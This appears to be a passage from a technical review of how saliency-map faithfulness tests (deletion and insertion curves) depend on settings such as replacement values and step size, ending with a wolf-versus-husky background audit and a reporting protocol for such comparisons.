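Their list combines three step sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur) and a choice of whether to normalize the map's scores, which makes 18 settings. The simplest normalization they describe keeps the pixels in the same order, so it can't change the area under the curve except through new random noise. There may therefore be closer to nine distinct settings.

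The saliency methods scored were LRP, gradient saliency and KernelSHAP. A small convolutional network classified 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 1,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST and 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, and a ResNet18 classified 100 ImageNet photographs. The starting setting used uniform noise, no normalization and steps of 28 pixels (224 on ImageNet).

Wickstrøm and colleagues' first attack improves the score of a single method. On ImageNet, it lowered LRP's deletion area from 129.6 to 41.5 (lower is better). These areas are too large to be average probabilities, so they apparently didn't divide by the number of readings. Without that division, doubling the step halves the area even if the curve stays the same. If the attack used the largest step, LRP's average reading fell from about 0.58 to 0.37, which is still a large change.

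The second attack favours one method over the other two, and it is more informative because all three share the same step size. These are the methods with the best score in each case:

| Dataset | Starting setting | Attack for LRP | Attack for saliency | Attack for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
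| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

By choosing the settings, an author could have made any of three methods win on the chest X-rays, and either of two on the digits. The attack never changed the winner on the other two datasets. Another of the 18 settings might have done so, because the search maximises a gap in scores rather than trying to change which method comes first.

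### Averaging over settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks, which prevents an author from improving a method's score by picking one favourable setting. With three methods, first place counts as 0, second as 0.33 and third as 0.67. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41.

On ImageNet, saliency's mean rank was 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.33, which is about as large as that mean allows. Saliency must therefore have ranked first or last under nearly every setting. The mean alone makes it look like a slightly weak method, but its rank depends almost entirely on the settings. These figures call for some caution because the published ranks and scores don't fully agree. LRP's mean rank on FashionMNIST has a standard deviation of zero, which would put it second every time, yet it has the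 worst score in some of the settings reported elsewhere in the paper.

The result also depends on which replacements are averaged. Two of the three here are noise, so noise makes up two thirds of the average. In one comparison on MNIST, saliency ranked first with uniform noise and LRP ranked first with blur. Swapping the Gaussian noise for a second blur of a different width could therefore shift the average towards LRP.

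A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are compared, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose only A and B are compared, and A beats B under two of three settings. A has the better average rank. Now add two weak methods that come third and fourth under the two settings where A wins, but land between B and A under the other. A now places first, first and fourth, while B places second, second and first, so B has the better average even though neither method's maps have changed.

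*Learn to Rank* averages areas instead of ranks. It introduces AHA, which trains a second network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion, and can refine each map with a few extra training steps on the image. On a ViT-B/32 network, AHA with three such steps is nearly level with TIS in average insertion area. The paper's results for each replacement make it possible to try other averages:

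| Replacement values included | TIS | AHA, refined |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.556 | 0.527 |
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| Blur | 0.673 | 0.699 |
| All three | 0.609 | 0.608 |
| Mean and blur | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| Black and mean | 0.578 | 0.563 |

The combined score is tied because two clear results offset each other. AHA leads when black is left out, and TIS leads when blur is left out. Averaging ranks would favour TIS more clearly, because it ranks first, first and second among the ten entries, while refined AHA ranks third, second and first.

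Across all ten entries, Kendall's tau between the black and blur rankings is 0.73 for insertion and 0.91 for deletion. Most pairs therefore keep their order, and listing the pairs that swap is more informative than reporting tau alone.

Averaging reduces chance errors, such as those from different draws of noise. The differences between black and blurred replacements are systematic, so averaging over more replacements doesn't cancel them.

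### What the map is meant to claim

Averaging also assumes that every setting measures the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues argue that many don't. They call faithfulness "incompletely specified" because, even if everyone agrees that a faithful explanation is accurate about the model, a saliency map can be interpreted in different ways. It could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted pixels, or that those pixels are enough to support it.

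On their account, a tester completes the definition by choosing which edited inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the responses. For an insertion area, the edited inputs contain only the top-ranked pixels, a high class score counts in the map's favour, and the area is the average of the scores.

Shanklin and colleagues separate choices that change what is being tested from ordinary measurement error. Step size mostly belongs with error, so a tester should use the finest step that is practical. MoRF and LeRF test different claims, so neither is a more precise version of the other. The replacement value, in their view, can belong to either category, depending on what the test is used for.

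Lenders in the United States must tell a rejected credit applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the model's inputs. The reference applicant serves the same purpose as a replacement value in an image test.

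This use supports a reference near the approval threshold. The notice should show the applicant where the application fell short, and the official guidance gives a comparison with people at or just above the passing score as one example. The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a much stronger reference applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

The intended use of the explanations doesn't determine how to treat interactions between factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score (in log-odds), but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each of the paired factors 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the paired factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting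 either named factor. Scoring each factor by its own removal fixes this case but fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the two dogs in the photograph. Shanklin and colleagues can justify one setting but have to leave the other open, even with a statute and official guidance to consult.

Much of the research on deletion curves aims to find a setting that works everywhere. Picard and colleagues optimize one replacement image per network, and Blücher and colleagues want a score that barely changes with the replacement. That work is useful even if Shanklin and colleagues are right, because some faults spoil a test whatever the map is meant to show. When black squares make a network classify a photograph as a crossword puzzle, its output gives little information about the photograph underneath. General tests can rule out such settings, and researchers can then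 choose among the rest according to their purpose.

An author can also misuse a purpose-based choice by looking at the scores first and thinking of a suitable purpose afterwards. The justification is worth much more if the author writes it down before running the test.

### Checking reliance on the background

For example, a classifier may tell wolves from huskies by the snow, and an auditor may want to know whether to trust a saliency map that highlights it.

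Diffusion inpainting is a bad choice for this audit because the inpainting model may paint the snow back. It did well in Blücher and colleagues' random-deletion tests, so someone looking for the best general setting might choose it and report the difference score. Picard and colleagues' optimized image can't restore the snow, so it is the safer general option, although it leaves seams around the animal.

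An auditor can design a more specific test by starting from the claim. Suppose the map is meant to show that the network would not have classified the animal as a wolf without the snow. The auditor should then remove the top-ranked regions first and compare the photograph with the same animal in other surroundings. Grass from photographs without animals is a sensible replacement, particularly if the classifier will have to work on grass. Using real content from other photographs is a problem in a general benchmark, but not in this test. If the answer changes from wolf to husky when grass replaces snow, the network relies on the background, whether the snow was evidence for "wolf" or the grass was evidence for "husky". The edit still leaves seams, so the auditor should also paste snow from another photograph over the original snow and check that the answer stays the same.

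The gap between the wolf and husky logits is the natural output, since the question is about those two classes. The curve also has to run far enough. If snow covers 60% of the picture, a curve that stops after deleting 15% of the picture leaves at least three quarters of the snow in place.

To test whether snow alone is enough for the network to predict "wolf", the auditor reverses the order, keeping the snow and replacing the animal. If the prediction requires both snow and a dog-like shape, the results would support the claim that snow is necessary but contradict the claim that it is sufficient, so averaging them would hide the difference.

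*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) uses object outlines for its main results, which suits testing whether a map for "dog" highlights the dog. In this audit, scoring against an outline of the animal would mark the correct map as wrong.

The auditor can test the settings on a network with a known shortcut. *Learn to Rank* made one by fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every training image of sunglasses, and the network's accuracy on sunglasses pictures with the circle rose to 100%. The paper used the network for a different purpose, to show that refining a map moves it towards the circle. If accuracy drops again when the circle is absent, a map that marks only the circle should score better than one that marks only the sunglasses. Settings that fail to show this are unsuitable for finding shortcuts of that kind. For the wolf classifier,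 the auditor could plant a background texture instead of a circle.

### A reporting protocol

Whatever the purpose, a paper can give readers enough to check how far its ranking depends on the settings. It should include:

- The exact replacement tensor, which is the array of numbers that overwrites the pixels after preprocessing, or the code and random seed that generate it. Words such as "mean" and "zero" fit several different arrays.
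- The patch and the step as separate entries, with the rules for pooling scores and breaking ties, because each of the four can change the area.
- Both removal orders with the same replacement, as two areas, because a difference score alone can hide a disagreement between them.
- The full curves, down to the completely replaced image. Readers can then apply another normalization or an earlier stopping point without running the network again.
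- The random-order area for every network and replacement. It shows whether a map beats chance and how much room each order leaves for good maps to stand out.
- The class and the output scale. Saving the logits of all classes is better still, because probability, accuracy and the gap between two classes all follow from them. For 50 readings and a thousand classes, that takes about 200 kilobytes per curve.
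- Kendall's tau between the rankings under at least two defensible settings, with its uncertainty over images and a list of the pairs that swap. A comparison of three methods allows only four values of tau without ties (1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1), so there the list matters more than the number.

The uncertainty in tau requires no further runs of the network if the tester has kept the area for each image:

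1. Draw a new sample of images from the original set, with repeats allowed, until it is as large as the original.
2. Compute every method's average area on that sample under both settings.
3. Rank the methods under each setting and compute tau.
4. Repeat a thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

Each sample must use the same images for all methods and both settings, because differences between easy and hard images would otherwise add noise to the comparison.

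*What Pixels Are Enough?* reports confidence intervals and paired tests between SEAMS and each rival, corrected for the number of comparisons. The tests show that SEAMS's lead under each setting is unlikely to be due to chance. They don't cover the order of the nine rivals, which changed considerably between the two settings. More images would narrow the intervals but would not make the two rankings agree.

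The full protocol is practical to run with patches. Testing eight methods on 1,000 images, with two removal orders and 50 readings per curve, takes 800,000 runs of the network for one replacement value. Repeating the test with a second replacement value on 200 of the images adds 160,000 runs. Random removal orders require further runs, but the same runs can be used for all the methods.

The tester should also choose the settings, and the reason for each, before seeing any method's score. The attack by Wickstrøm and colleagues works only for someone who can compare the scores before choosing the settings. Kakati and Puhan did part of this by setting the criteria for their blur check in advance.
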